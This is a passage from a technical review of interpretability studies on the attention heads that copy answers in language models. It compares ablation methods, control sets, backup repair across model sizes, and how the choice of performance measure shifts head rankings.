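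As an invented example, suppose a head writes between 3.9 and 4.1 in some direction on every problem, averaging 4.0. Zeroing the head removes about 4, which could disrupt any later component that relies on that constant. Replacing its output with the average changes it by at most 0.1. If the head carries almost no information about the particular problem, it can't determine which number the model copies, however much zeroing it lowers accuracy.

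Head 14.4 fits this pattern. Nearly all of the 19.4 points of damage came from removing the head's average output, so they are poor evidence that it copies the answer. The type of ablation can therefore change which head ranks first. Head 14.4 might still carry information that other heads can replace, which ablating a single head would not reveal.

Mean ablation of 20 heads (9.6% of Gemma's total) caused a much larger loss of 52 points. Liu therefore describes Gemma's profile as concentrated but compensable. On this account, one head dominates under zero ablation, and the model can compensate for losing that head's varying signal but not for losing the signals of 20 heads at once. This explanation of the two results is plausible, but Liu again reports no control with 20 random heads.

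Liu reports a K50 of 5 for Gemma under zero ablation, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If these are the five heads whose removal caused a 4.9-point drop, removing 20 heads would cause a drop of less than 10 points, about half the drop from removing head 14.4 alone. The K50 may come from a different ordering of the heads.

### Are these copying heads?

The ablations identify heads that the answer depends on. As with the 25 extra heads in the induction experiment, some may direct other heads without writing the answer themselves. Liu did not use direct logit attribution to measure what the heads write on the maths problems, but did compare them with induction heads, which were identified on repeated random sequences of digits and maths symbols.

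In Gemma, seven of the top 20 heads were also among the top 20 induction heads, and head 18.6 ranked first for both induction and attention to the answer. The overlap was five heads in Llama and two in Qwen, where chance would give about one. Liu sees a trend from Gemma, which copies mostly with induction heads, to Qwen, which does not. But the Qwen comparison uses heads chosen by patching. When Liu ranked Qwen's heads by attention instead, the correlation with the induction scores was 0.25, the same as reported for Llama, so part of the contrast may come from the choice of ranking.

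### Seven and eight billion parameters

Liu tested only the behaviour of the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both still needed the right answer to be somewhere in the solution. With all numbers wrong, they answered correctly about 1% of the time, compared with 95% for Qwen and 80% for Llama when only the intermediate numbers were wrong. Llama-8B used the steps more than the 1B model, since wrong intermediate numbers lowered its accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the 1B model.

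Planted wrong numbers had much less influence. Qwen-7B copied them 9.5% of the time, and Llama-8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the kind of wrong number. Liu calls these results preliminary because they cover only one model from each family. Factors other than size may also matter. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model copied planted numbers 70.6% of the time, less often than the ordinary version.

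Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found much more copying in the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The test gave models a correct solution whose final line stated a wrong answer. On one set of 100 problems, Qwen-7B gave that answer 59% of the time. On another set of 200, which worded the wrong answer more strongly, it did so 100% of the time if the number's sign is ignored, and 30% under strict scoring. Under either method, the model never gave the right answer on that set.

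One likely reason for the gap is that Garcia replaced the line that stated the right answer, while Liu's planted sentence came after it. If so, larger models may be better at choosing between two stated answers than at rejecting a wrong answer when it is the only one stated. Garcia also found that Qwen-7B followed the wrong answer only 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question instead of at the end. Some larger models followed a wrong answer at the end less often than Qwen-7B did, with rates of 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. But Qwen3-8B followed it 73% of the time and Qwen3-14B 48%, so the size at which copying fades depends on the model family.

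Neither study ablated heads in models with 7 billion or more parameters. The larger models might use the same kinds of heads with better-directed attention, or they might rely more on recalculation.

Comparing the three models also can't show that their head profiles are architecture-specific, as Liu describes them, because the models differ in training data, size and vocabulary as well, and there is only one of each. On the name task, He's group found differences even between models that share GPT-2 small's architecture, so testing several training runs of one architecture would show whether its head profile is stable.

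The task is also narrow. Liu found the same dependence on the stated answer in a second set of arithmetic problems, but did not repeat the head ablations there. On logic puzzles whose answers are letters, shuffling the solution's steps cut Qwen's accuracy from 89.5% to 39.5%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, whereas on the school maths problems the shuffled solution kept most of its benefit. The arithmetic results don't show whether the heads that copy a final number would also copy a letter, a name or a sentence.

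## The name task in other models and at larger sizes

Liu's three chat models seemed to copy numbers with different arrangements of heads. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three other models on the name task and concluded that each solves it differently. If that is right, the account of GPT-2 small's name movers may not apply to other models.

All three models have about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different collections of text. OLMoE was trained on the same kind of text as OLMo, but it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 64 separate networks ("experts") in place of a single MLP and uses only eight of them for any one token, so about a billion of the model's 7 billion parameters are active at a time.

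Xu built 500 sentences, all from the same template as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct name came first in half of them.

| Model | Right name is the top prediction | Right name scores above the wrong one | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | 99.8% | 4.00 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | 100% | 3.64 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | 99.6% | 3.95 |

OLMoE scores the right name above the wrong one as reliably as the other models do, but on about 41% of sentences it scores some other word, such as a function word, above both names. Xu mostly reports ablation results as how often the right name is the top prediction, which doesn't separate choosing the wrong name from choosing a word that is neither name.

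### Choosing heads by where they look

To find candidate name movers, Xu measured each head's average attention $A$ from the last word to each mention of a name, and computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{A(\text{right name})}{\max\big(A(\text{first mention of the other name}),\ A(\text{second mention})\big)}$$

A head that puts 0.5 of its attention on "Mary", 0.1 on the first "John" and 0.05 on the second scores 5. Xu ablated the five highest-scoring heads in each model. These heads scored from 4.7 to 19.9 in Pythia, but only from about 2.2 to 7.7 in the other two models.

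This score depends only on where a head attends. The suppressing heads of GPT-2 small also attend to the right name, but they lower the model's score for it, so they could rank highly too. A top five chosen this way may include some heads that copy "Mary" and others that suppress it, and ablating them together could push the answer either way. The copy score that Wang's group used would distinguish the two kinds, but Xu did not compute it.

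The ratio also doesn't depend on how much attention the names get in total. A head that puts 2% of its attention on "Mary", 0.1% on "John" and the rest on the start of the input scores 20, as high as Pythia's top candidate. Heads like this may be common, because Xu classified between 54% and 78% of the heads in these models as attending mainly to the first token. Xu required the counterparts of the S-inhibition heads to put at least 10% of their attention on the repeated name, but describes no such minimum for the name movers.

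### Ablating the top five, with ten controls

Xu mean-ablated the five heads, averaging over the batch of sentences, and recorded the change in how often the right name was the top prediction. For comparison, Xu drew ten random control sets from the remaining heads, matched by layer. The table gives changes in percentage points. The "distance" rows give the gap between the selected set and the average control, divided by the standard deviation of the controls.

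| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five name-mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Controls: mean ± standard deviation | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Distance | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Five heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Controls: mean ± standard deviation | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |
| Distance | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 (less harm than controls) |

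By this measure, only OLMoE has name movers that clearly matter more than random heads. In OLMo, removing the candidates caused a 17-point drop, but removing five random heads from the same layers caused a drop of nearly 10 points, and the difference was less than one standard deviation. In Pythia, removing the candidates improved accuracy.

Xu reports the comparison as a ratio, which is 34 for OLMoE's name movers. This ratio is unreliable because the average control effect is close to zero. With ten controls and a standard deviation of 5.1, the average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The true average could easily be −2, which would make the ratio 9. The distance between the name movers and the controls in standard deviations would change much less.

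Using ten random sets of heads as controls instead of one also changed some conclusions. With a single random set, Xu found that ablating random heads in OLMo improved accuracy by 5 points, and described the 32-point drop from ablating the heads that attend to the repeated name as infinitely specific. Averaged over ten random sets, ablation instead lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. The effect of the heads that attend to the repeated name still seems real, but ablating random heads in those layers also does some harm.

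### Do the three models use different mechanisms?

Xu interprets the results as showing that the three models do the same task in different ways. In Pythia, ablating heads that attend to the previous token did the most damage, cutting accuracy by 82 points. The most damaging ablation in OLMo was removing the heads that attend to the repeated name, and in OLMoE it was removing the name movers.

The models look more alike when compared by logit difference. Ablating the heads that attend to the repeated name did not change OLMoE's accuracy, but it cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so heads of this kind matter in all three models. Xu recommends reporting both measures but gives the logit difference for only a few ablations, so the models can't be fully compared on that measure.

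The previous-token result is better evidence of a real difference. The same kind of ablation raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads help induction heads detect the repeated name. If they did the same in Pythia, ablating its induction heads should also reduce accuracy, but it did so by only 1 point. Either the previous-token heads do something else in Pythia, or other heads can replace the induction heads. Xu's ten-control test did not include the previous-token heads. Xu also doesn't report how removing them affected the logit difference, and Pythia may have stopped predicting names at all.

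*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) gives a reason to expect more similarity. In models of different sizes, name movers and copy-suppression heads formed at similar points in training. The algorithm for the name task often stayed the same while the individual heads changed.

As with Liu's models, there is only one training run of each, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the first paper in the same series, Xu trained one small architecture with 128 heads six times, changing only the random seed. Each model learned to copy a code word from earlier in the text ("The secret code is …"), but two of them relied on heads at opposite ends of the network. In one, ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating all 32 heads in the last two layers left it at 83%. In the other, ablating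 four heads in the last two layers cut accuracy from 53% to 27%.

### Reversing Pythia's preference

Pythia still favored the right name when Xu ablated either of its two late groups of heads alone, the five name-mover candidates or the five heads that attend to the repeated name. Ablating both groups cut accuracy from 90.4% to 37.6% and the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47. The right name is about 55 times as probable as the wrong one in the intact model, but after the joint ablation the wrong name is about 1.6 times as probable as the right one.

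The separate effects were +7 and −33 points, which would add up to −26, but the joint effect was −53. Removing the name-mover candidates therefore helps the intact model by 7 points but hurts it by about 20 once the other five heads are gone. This pattern makes backup heads hard to find, and it is a good reason not to dismiss the candidates based on ablating them alone. Xu does dismiss them, classing them as "correlates", heads that attend to the right name without affecting the answer.

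The heads that remain after the joint ablation may copy any name in the text. They would then favour "John" because it occurs twice. Dahiya and Blondin saw the same preference in Pythia models early in training, before the models had developed suppression. Xu did not test this explanation.

Xu describes the late heads as a redundant route that works alongside the previous-token heads. But if either route were enough, removing one would do little damage. Removing the previous-token heads caused a drop of 82 points and removing the ten late heads caused a drop of 53, so the two groups look more like successive steps of one process. Xu also reports no controls for the joint ablation, which removes ten of Pythia 1B's 128 heads.

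### Can GPT-2 small do the task?

Xu reports that GPT-2 small cannot do the name task and that the three larger models are the smallest in the study that can. This contradicts the original study of the name movers, which examined GPT-2 small. In a third study, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) measured an accuracy of about 80%.

| Study | Sentences | Right name scores above the wrong one | Model's answer is the right name |
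|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000, from 15 templates | 99.3% | not given |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300, from 4 templates | not given | 79.7% |
| Xu | 500, from 1 template | 57% | 13% |

The first two rows are compatible because they use different measures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write three tokens and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. A model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still write neither, which fits the 49% average probability that Wang and colleagues found for the right name.

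Most of the failures that Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted came from sentences about "the keys", on which GPT-2 small failed 42 times out of 45. With the other seven objects it failed 19 times out of 255 (7.5%). When they generated the sentences again with other random seeds, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. A likely reason is that "gave the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the house", though they don't report which words the model wrote instead.

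The choice of measure can't explain Xu's figures, because the 57% comes from the same comparison that gave 99.3% in the original study. Guessing would give 50%. The prompts don't seem to explain them either. Xu's template is almost identical to one of the original 15, and GPT-2 small did the task for Gong's group, who also used a single template.

The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. Xu's table calls it "GPT-2 124M", and in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* that label refers to a model with GPT-2 small's architecture but different weights, trained from scratch on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using the public nanoGPT code. Xu's later paper doesn't name the checkpoint, so the cause remains unconfirmed. The names might have contributed too, because Xu chose ones that are single tokens for the three larger models and doesn't say whether they are single tokens for GPT-2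 too.

The name task does not require a billion parameters. Pythia-410M ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99% of sentences, according to *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*.

### Why matched controls are weak in early layers

Layer-matched controls are a useful baseline only if removing random heads from those layers does little damage, but removing them from the earliest layers often does a lot.

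Xu's clearest example comes from a different task, continuing sequences such as days of the week or numbers. In OLMo, the five heads that best matched the expected attention pattern were all in the first layer, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, to about zero. Ablating five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. In Pythia, ablating the selected heads lowered accuracy by 38 points, while the controls ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. The first layer does the initial processing of every token, so removing almost any five of its heads badly damages performance.

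The pool of controls is also small. OLMo has 16 heads in each layer, so only 11 were left after Xu set aside the selected five. Two random sets of five from these 11 share more than two heads on average, and each set removes nearly a third of the layer's heads.

Controls work much better when the selected heads are spread across layers and lie deeper in the network. On a year-comparison task, the five heads Xu selected in Pythia were in five different layers, the earliest being layer 4. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 69 points, while ablating any of the ten control sets had no noticeable effect.

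Name movers are usually in late layers, so the problem affects them less than it affects the heads they depend on. Previous-token heads are mostly in the first few layers, as are GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads. A large effect from ablating these early heads is therefore weaker evidence about copying than the same effect from ablating late heads.

Even well-chosen controls can give very different results. In an experiment on repeated random tokens, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that ablating one random set of heads in Pythia 1B raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. With eight other random sets, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%. Had the experiment used only the first set, ablating random heads would have appeared to improve copying accuracy ninefold.

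### An accounting identity for repair

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues divided a model's compensation for ablated heads into parts and measured each part in models of different sizes. They were interested in compression, which shrinks a model by rounding its weights or deleting parts of it.

Gupta's group first chose copying heads with a version of the retrieval score. On each sentence, a head scored half a point if its strongest attention from the last word was on the right name and the model's top prediction was that name. It scored the other half if it attended most from the second "John" to the first. This definition is loose, since a duplicate-token head can score half a point without copying anything, and 98 of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M qualified. But the group then ranked the heads by direct logit attribution and left out suppressing heads, so the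 heads at the top of the list directly raise the right name's logit.

Suppose we ablate the top few heads on this list. The identity uses five quantities, all in logits. Its direct contributions use the normalisation scale of the intact run.

- $D$, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the ablated heads were making to the logit difference.
- $R$, the release, is how much less the suppressing heads subtract after the ablation.
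- $B$, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers. Some may rise and others fall.
- $N$ is the remaining change, caused by the final normalisation step.
- $H$, the harm, is how far the logit difference actually falls.

They are related by

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

The logit difference is the sum of the direct contributions and a remainder from normalisation, so its change is the sum of their changes. Because the equation holds by definition for any model, the interesting question is how large each term is.

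In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, Gupta's group zeroed the ten highest-ranked heads. The logit difference fell by 0.97 less than the heads' direct contribution. Suppressing heads supplied 0.32 of this and the backup response 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation:

$$H = D - 0.32 - 0.51 - 0.14 = D - 0.97$$

In the intact model, the suppressing heads subtract 0.41 logits in total, so the ablation removed more than three quarters of that suppression. The backup heads' contribution had more room to grow, and with 20 or more heads ablated, it was at least twice as large as the contribution from reduced suppression.

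Repair also occurs when heads are damaged rather than zeroed out. Gupta's group rounded the weights of heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers, using deliberately crude settings. Ten heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### How repair changes with model size

The Pythia models are well suited to comparing sizes because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. The top ten heads supply anywhere from 1.3 to 3.7 logits, depending on the model, so ablating the same number of heads in each would not be a fair test. Gupta's group instead compared the models at an equal deficit of 0.5 logits, interpolating between the ablations they had run.

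After the ablation, Pythia-410M recovered about 0.55 logits, which left its logit difference slightly higher than before. Pythia-12B recovered only about a quarter of the 0.5 logits lost, so its logit difference stayed about 0.38 logits lower.

They then repeated the experiment at a deficit of about 0.8 logits. They chose the heads and the strength of the ablation on 1,000 sentences and measured the result on 2,000 new sentences, though these came from the same 30 templates.

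| Pythia model | Deficit | Release | Backup response | Normalisation | Harm | Harm as a share of the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 68% |

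The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and the three larger ones repaired less than half, so the change looks more like a sudden drop than a steady decline. The number of heads also jumps at that point, from 384 in the 1.4B model to 1,024 in the 2.8B model. With one model of each size, these results can't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more heads.

The source of the repair also differed among the smaller models. In the 410M model, most of it came from released suppression. The suppressing heads in the intact 410M model subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so there is much more suppression to release. In the 1B and 1.4B models, almost all of the repair came from backups, and in the 1B model a single head accounted for at least 90% of the increase among backup heads.

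Gupta's group suggest that small models overshoot their final logit difference in earlier layers. When they read out the logit difference after each layer, it rose above its final value and then fell in the four smaller models, but reached its maximum at the last layer in the two largest. Small models might need suppression to correct the overshoot, and they could then reduce that suppression when the copying heads are damaged. But the overshoot disappeared when the group compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

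The larger models do have backups. When Gupta's group held the heads that responded most in the 12B model at their original outputs, so that they could not compensate, the harm rose by 0.30 logits. Yet the net response of all the backup heads was only 0.07. Some heads probably respond in the opposite direction and cancel part of the help, but the group did not test this. The helpful response came from 34 heads in the 12B model and one in the 1B model.

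In the 1B model, holding that one head at its original output added only 0.10 logits of harm, even though the backup heads had been supplying more than a logit. When Gupta's group also held the suppressing heads fixed, the harm rose to 0.82 logits, about the whole deficit. The suppressing heads probably take over the repair when the backup head doesn't write the name. They then have less to suppress, so the release that was absent before appears. The division of repair into $R$ and $B$ therefore describes one ablation, and a different ablation can move repair from one term to the other.

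The pattern also appears in the OPT family of models. When the group rounded the copying heads' weights to 4 bits, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 41% in the 125-million-parameter OPT model to 98% in the 6.7-billion-parameter one. In Pythia it rose from 55% to 91%. All of these results come from templated name sentences. The split between terms depends on treating only two heads per model as suppressors, which may miss some in larger models. The total harm doesn't depend on that choice.

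### What this means for rankings made in small models

An ablation ranking orders heads by how much ablating them hurts performance, but in a small model, ablating heads that supply a large part of the answer can do almost no harm. In an invented example, a group of copying heads contributes 0.5 logits and an unrelated head contributes 0.2, and nothing compensates when the unrelated head is ablated. With the repair found in Pythia-410M, ablating the copying heads slightly raises the logit difference, so the unrelated head ranks above them. With the repair found in Pythia-12B, ablating the copying heads lowers the logit difference by 0.38, so they rank first, even though they contribute 0.5 logits in both cases.

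A top-k curve would be distorted in the same way. As k grows, the small model would lose the behaviour more slowly than the large one, so its copying would look more spread out. A researcher comparing the two curves might conclude that copying becomes more concentrated with size, when only the repair had changed. The mistake could also matter in practice, because a head that is safe to remove from a small model may not be safe to remove from a larger one.

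This probably explains part of Xu's result for Pythia 1B. Xu found that ablating five name-mover candidates improved accuracy, and took this as evidence that the heads don't cause the right answer. In the same model, Gupta's group zeroed heads that were directly adding 0.8 logits to the right name's lead, and the lead grew by 0.23. Ablation can therefore improve results even when the ablated heads do much of the copying. The two studies chose their heads differently and may not have ablated the same ones, so direct logit attribution on Xu's five heads would help test whether this explanation applies to them.

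### Heads that copy an answer letter in a 70-billion-parameter model

Researchers had already looked for copying heads in much larger models. In 2022, Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium and found that few heads directly influenced the answer, though some of these didn't attend to either name. In 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues examined Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*

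Lieberum's group used multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. The model has to answer by copying a label from the question, which smaller models could not do. Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 68% for the full model. The group used six topics on which the full model did well, so they could study how it picks the letter instead of what it knows.

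For each head and MLP layer, the researchers computed the direct contribution to the right letter's logit, minus the average contribution to the four letters. Across 128 questions, 32 heads (0.6% of the model's heads) and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of all the positive contributions. That figure excludes negative contributions, so these 45 components would make up a larger share of the net total. When the researchers took the outputs of all 45 from one question and inserted them into another with a different answer, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

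Only some of the 32 heads, called "correct letter" heads, copy the right letter. Others spread their attention evenly over the four letters or attend mostly to the same letter whatever the answer is.

Correct letter heads can't work in quite the same way as name movers, because the label "B" comes before the text of option B. The model can't look ahead, so nothing stored at the label shows whether that option is right. Other heads, mainly 24.18, attend from the last position to the text of the right answer and bring back information about which option it was. This information shapes the queries of the correct letter heads and directs them towards the answer. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers in a similar way, but away from the repeated name.

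Lieberum and colleagues only partly explained what that information is. They could shrink the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without loss in performance, and these dimensions seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "second item". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the simplified heads recovered only between a third and a half of the loss, so part of the mechanism must be specific to the usual four letters.

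A component's direct contribution also only loosely predicted the effect of patching it. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, while head 24.18 had a large total effect that ran mostly through other heads. Lieberum's group couldn't satisfactorily explain the first discrepancy. They suggested that later layers may weaken a logit that has become too strong, and they suspected that backup heads distorted some of their other results. Both would be forms of repair in a model nearly six times the size of Pythia-12B, so the decline Gupta's group measured may not hold for every large model. But the Chinchilla study didn't measure release or backups separately.

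## Checking an ablation ranking of copying heads

The repair that Gupta's group measured happens inside the model, so it can distort a ranking even when the researcher makes no mistakes. A ranking can also be wrong because of a bug in the code, a poor measure of performance or a weak comparison. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined these problems while auditing an existing head-ablation program on GPT-2 small.

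In the test task, the model reads four common words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to predict the fourth, as in "tree house water light. tree house water". Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and ranked them by how much the right word's score fell.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

In each layer of GPT-2 small, each of the 12 attention heads produces 64 numbers at every position. The model joins these into one list of 768 numbers, multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result, also 768 numbers long, to the residual stream.

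Zero ablation of a head should set its 64 numbers to zero before the output projection. The program that Huang audited zeroed 64 numbers after the projection, where each number can mix contributions from all 12 heads, so it removed part of the heads' combined output. The list of numbers has the same length before and after the projection, so the program ran normally and appeared to switch off one head.

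In a made-up layer with two heads, head A produces the number 2 and head B produces the number 1. The projection computes two outputs, A + 3B and 2A + B.

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Intact layer | 5 | 5 |
| Head A removed correctly | 3 | 1 |
| First output zeroed by mistake | 0 | 5 |

Removing head A should subtract 2 from the first output and 4 from the second. The mistaken version leaves A's contribution of 4 in place and removes head B's contribution of 3.

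Huang ran both versions of the ablation on the same prompts. The damage measured for each head in the faulty version had a correlation of only 0.057 with the damage measured in the correct version, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. Two random lists of five from 144 heads would share none about 84% of the time, so the faulty ranking looks unrelated to the correct one. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with six layers, the correlation was 0.001.

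This kind of error is hard to notice because the faulty program still changes the model's output and produces a ranking with some large effects and many small ones. Huang's code therefore runs automatic tests before the experiment to check that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's 64 numbers and that switching off the intervention restores the original output exactly.

### Accuracy at 0% and near 100%

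GPT-2 small chose the right fourth word on 99.5% of the copying prompts, but got 0.0% right on a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of damage from ablation on either task.

If accuracy is already 0%, no ablation can lower it. If it is near 100%, a large effect will lower it, but a moderate one may not. The right word's average log-probability on the copying task was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the five highest-ranked heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which would reduce the probability to about 29%. As long as no other word's probability rises above 29%, the model still gives the right answer and accuracy doesn't change.

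Log-probability can show such changes because it has no lower limit. Halving a probability lowers its natural logarithm by 0.69, whether from 40% to 20% or from 0.04% to 0.02%. The average log-probability on the addition task was −7.44, and ablations could still raise or lower it.

Plain probability also has a floor, so a ranking based on it can miss heads that work against copying. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" in name-task sentences to "Mary", then restored one head at a time to its output on the original sentence. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. After the change, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a suppressing head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022,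 which fell short of the 0.027 drop needed for detection. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they detected neither negative name mover. Using the logit difference, they detected both heads in each case.

Log-probability is also less specific than the logit difference. It falls whenever an ablation shifts probability to unrelated words, even if the right word remains more probable than the others in the prompt. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it cancels the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally. Huang's task has no single wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted, but the average logit of the three repeated words could be used instead.

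### Held-out prompts and random heads

Suppose that no head mattered to a task and every measured effect was noise. The five heads out of 144 with the largest measured effects would still look important, because the researcher chose them for those large effects. On new prompts, their average effect would drop to about zero.

Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half before measuring any head, chose the top five heads on one half, and measured them on the other. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.974, so the order hardly depended on which half was used.

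Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets matched by layer. Three of the selected heads are in layer 0, so each layer-matched set contains three distinct heads from the other nine in that layer. This avoids picking the same head more than once or using the selected heads as their own controls.

| Average fall in the right word's log-probability | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
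|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads, new prompts | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random sets: average (middle 90%) | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched sets: average (middle 90%) | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

None of the 2,000 control sets for GPT-2 small reached 0.412. With *k* of *B* sets matching or beating the selected heads, Huang computes the p-value as

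$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

which for 0 of 1,000 is about 0.001, the smallest value that 1,000 draws can give.

These controls needed no extra runs of the model, because Huang computed each set's score by averaging the single-head effects already measured. The whole GPT-2 small experiment took 199 seconds on a laptop processor. But using averages also meant that the experiment never removed five heads together, so it can't detect heads that back each other up.

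The held-out prompts came from the same generator as the others, with the same sentence form and pool of words. The correlation of 0.974 therefore shows that the ranking is repeatable on this task, but not that the same heads would rank highest on other copying tasks.

### Are the five heads copying heads?

Huang tested whether the damage was specific to copying by subtracting each head's effect on the addition task from its effect on the copying task. The difference averaged 0.139 for the five selected heads and 0.011 for random sets, but about 8% of random sets produced a difference at least as large as the selected heads did (p = 0.078). Huang then committed to reporting the result of one more run, with 500 prompts per task. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274.

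The selected heads also matter for adding numbers. In the first run, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 on average, two thirds as much as on the copying task. That is a large drop for a task GPT-2 small can't do, and it suggests that much of the damage is not specific to copying.

The selected heads are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Four are in the first two layers and one is in the last. None is a name mover or among the five heads of GPT-2 small with the highest induction scores on repeated random tokens (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10). Only 0.10 has a known part in copying. It is one of the heads in the name circuit that attend from a repeated name to its first mention, which would help determine where other heads attend.

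Huang doesn't claim that these heads perform induction, and doesn't report where the known induction heads ranked. The induction heads may have ranked low because they can substitute for one another, so removing one would do little. The model could also solve the task another way, by finding the only one of the four words that hasn't appeared twice, roughly as it finds "Mary".

Heads in the first layers can matter to almost everything a model does. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched six Llama and Qwen models for heads that particular skills depend on. Removing the five heads they found for maths from Llama 3.1 8B cut its score on school maths problems by 41 percentage points and its general language scores by one. But the search also kept finding a few heads whose removal hurt many tasks. They called these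 universal heads, all of which were in the first two layers, and excluded them from the task lists.

Removing one universal head, head 1.29 in Llama 3.1 8B, cut maths scores by 81 points, coding by 63 and general language by 38. On the maths problems the model often repeated a single sentence, and on one coding test it wrote the same prime-number function whatever the question was.

Bair and colleagues did not study GPT-2, so Huang's early heads may be something else. But a head that most tasks depend on would pass nearly all of Huang's tests. It would rank high on both halves of the prompts, and ablating it would do far more damage than ablating random heads. Ablating it would also do more damage than ablating the layer-matched sets, since a layer has few such heads and the matching excludes the selected ones. Only the comparison with another task could show that other tasks depend on it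 too.

The result of that comparison depends on the choice of other task. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed, with a difference of 0.492 against 0.023 for random sets (p = 0.001). Three of those five heads are again in layer 0. A head that helps the model process ordinary words, but matters less for numbers, would also pass. A better comparison for copying would use the same words without the repetition, as the induction gain does.

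### How the replacement value changes the ranking

All of Huang's ablations set a head's output to zero. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters on the name task in GPT-2 small. A replacement value can do damage by deleting information the model needed, or by giving later components wrong information, for example by making the sentence look like a different one, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion measures the head's importance.

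To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with whichever fixed value does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \text{average over } x \text{ of } L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's prediction on input $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent.

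No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best fixed value. Zero and the mean are themselves fixed values, so they can't do less. Resample ablation uses a random value, so its damage is an average over many fixed values, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage from these methods must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson found that the extra damage made up most of the total. For the median head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. They also compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces each component's output with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names.

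| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean over the task sentences | 0.825 |
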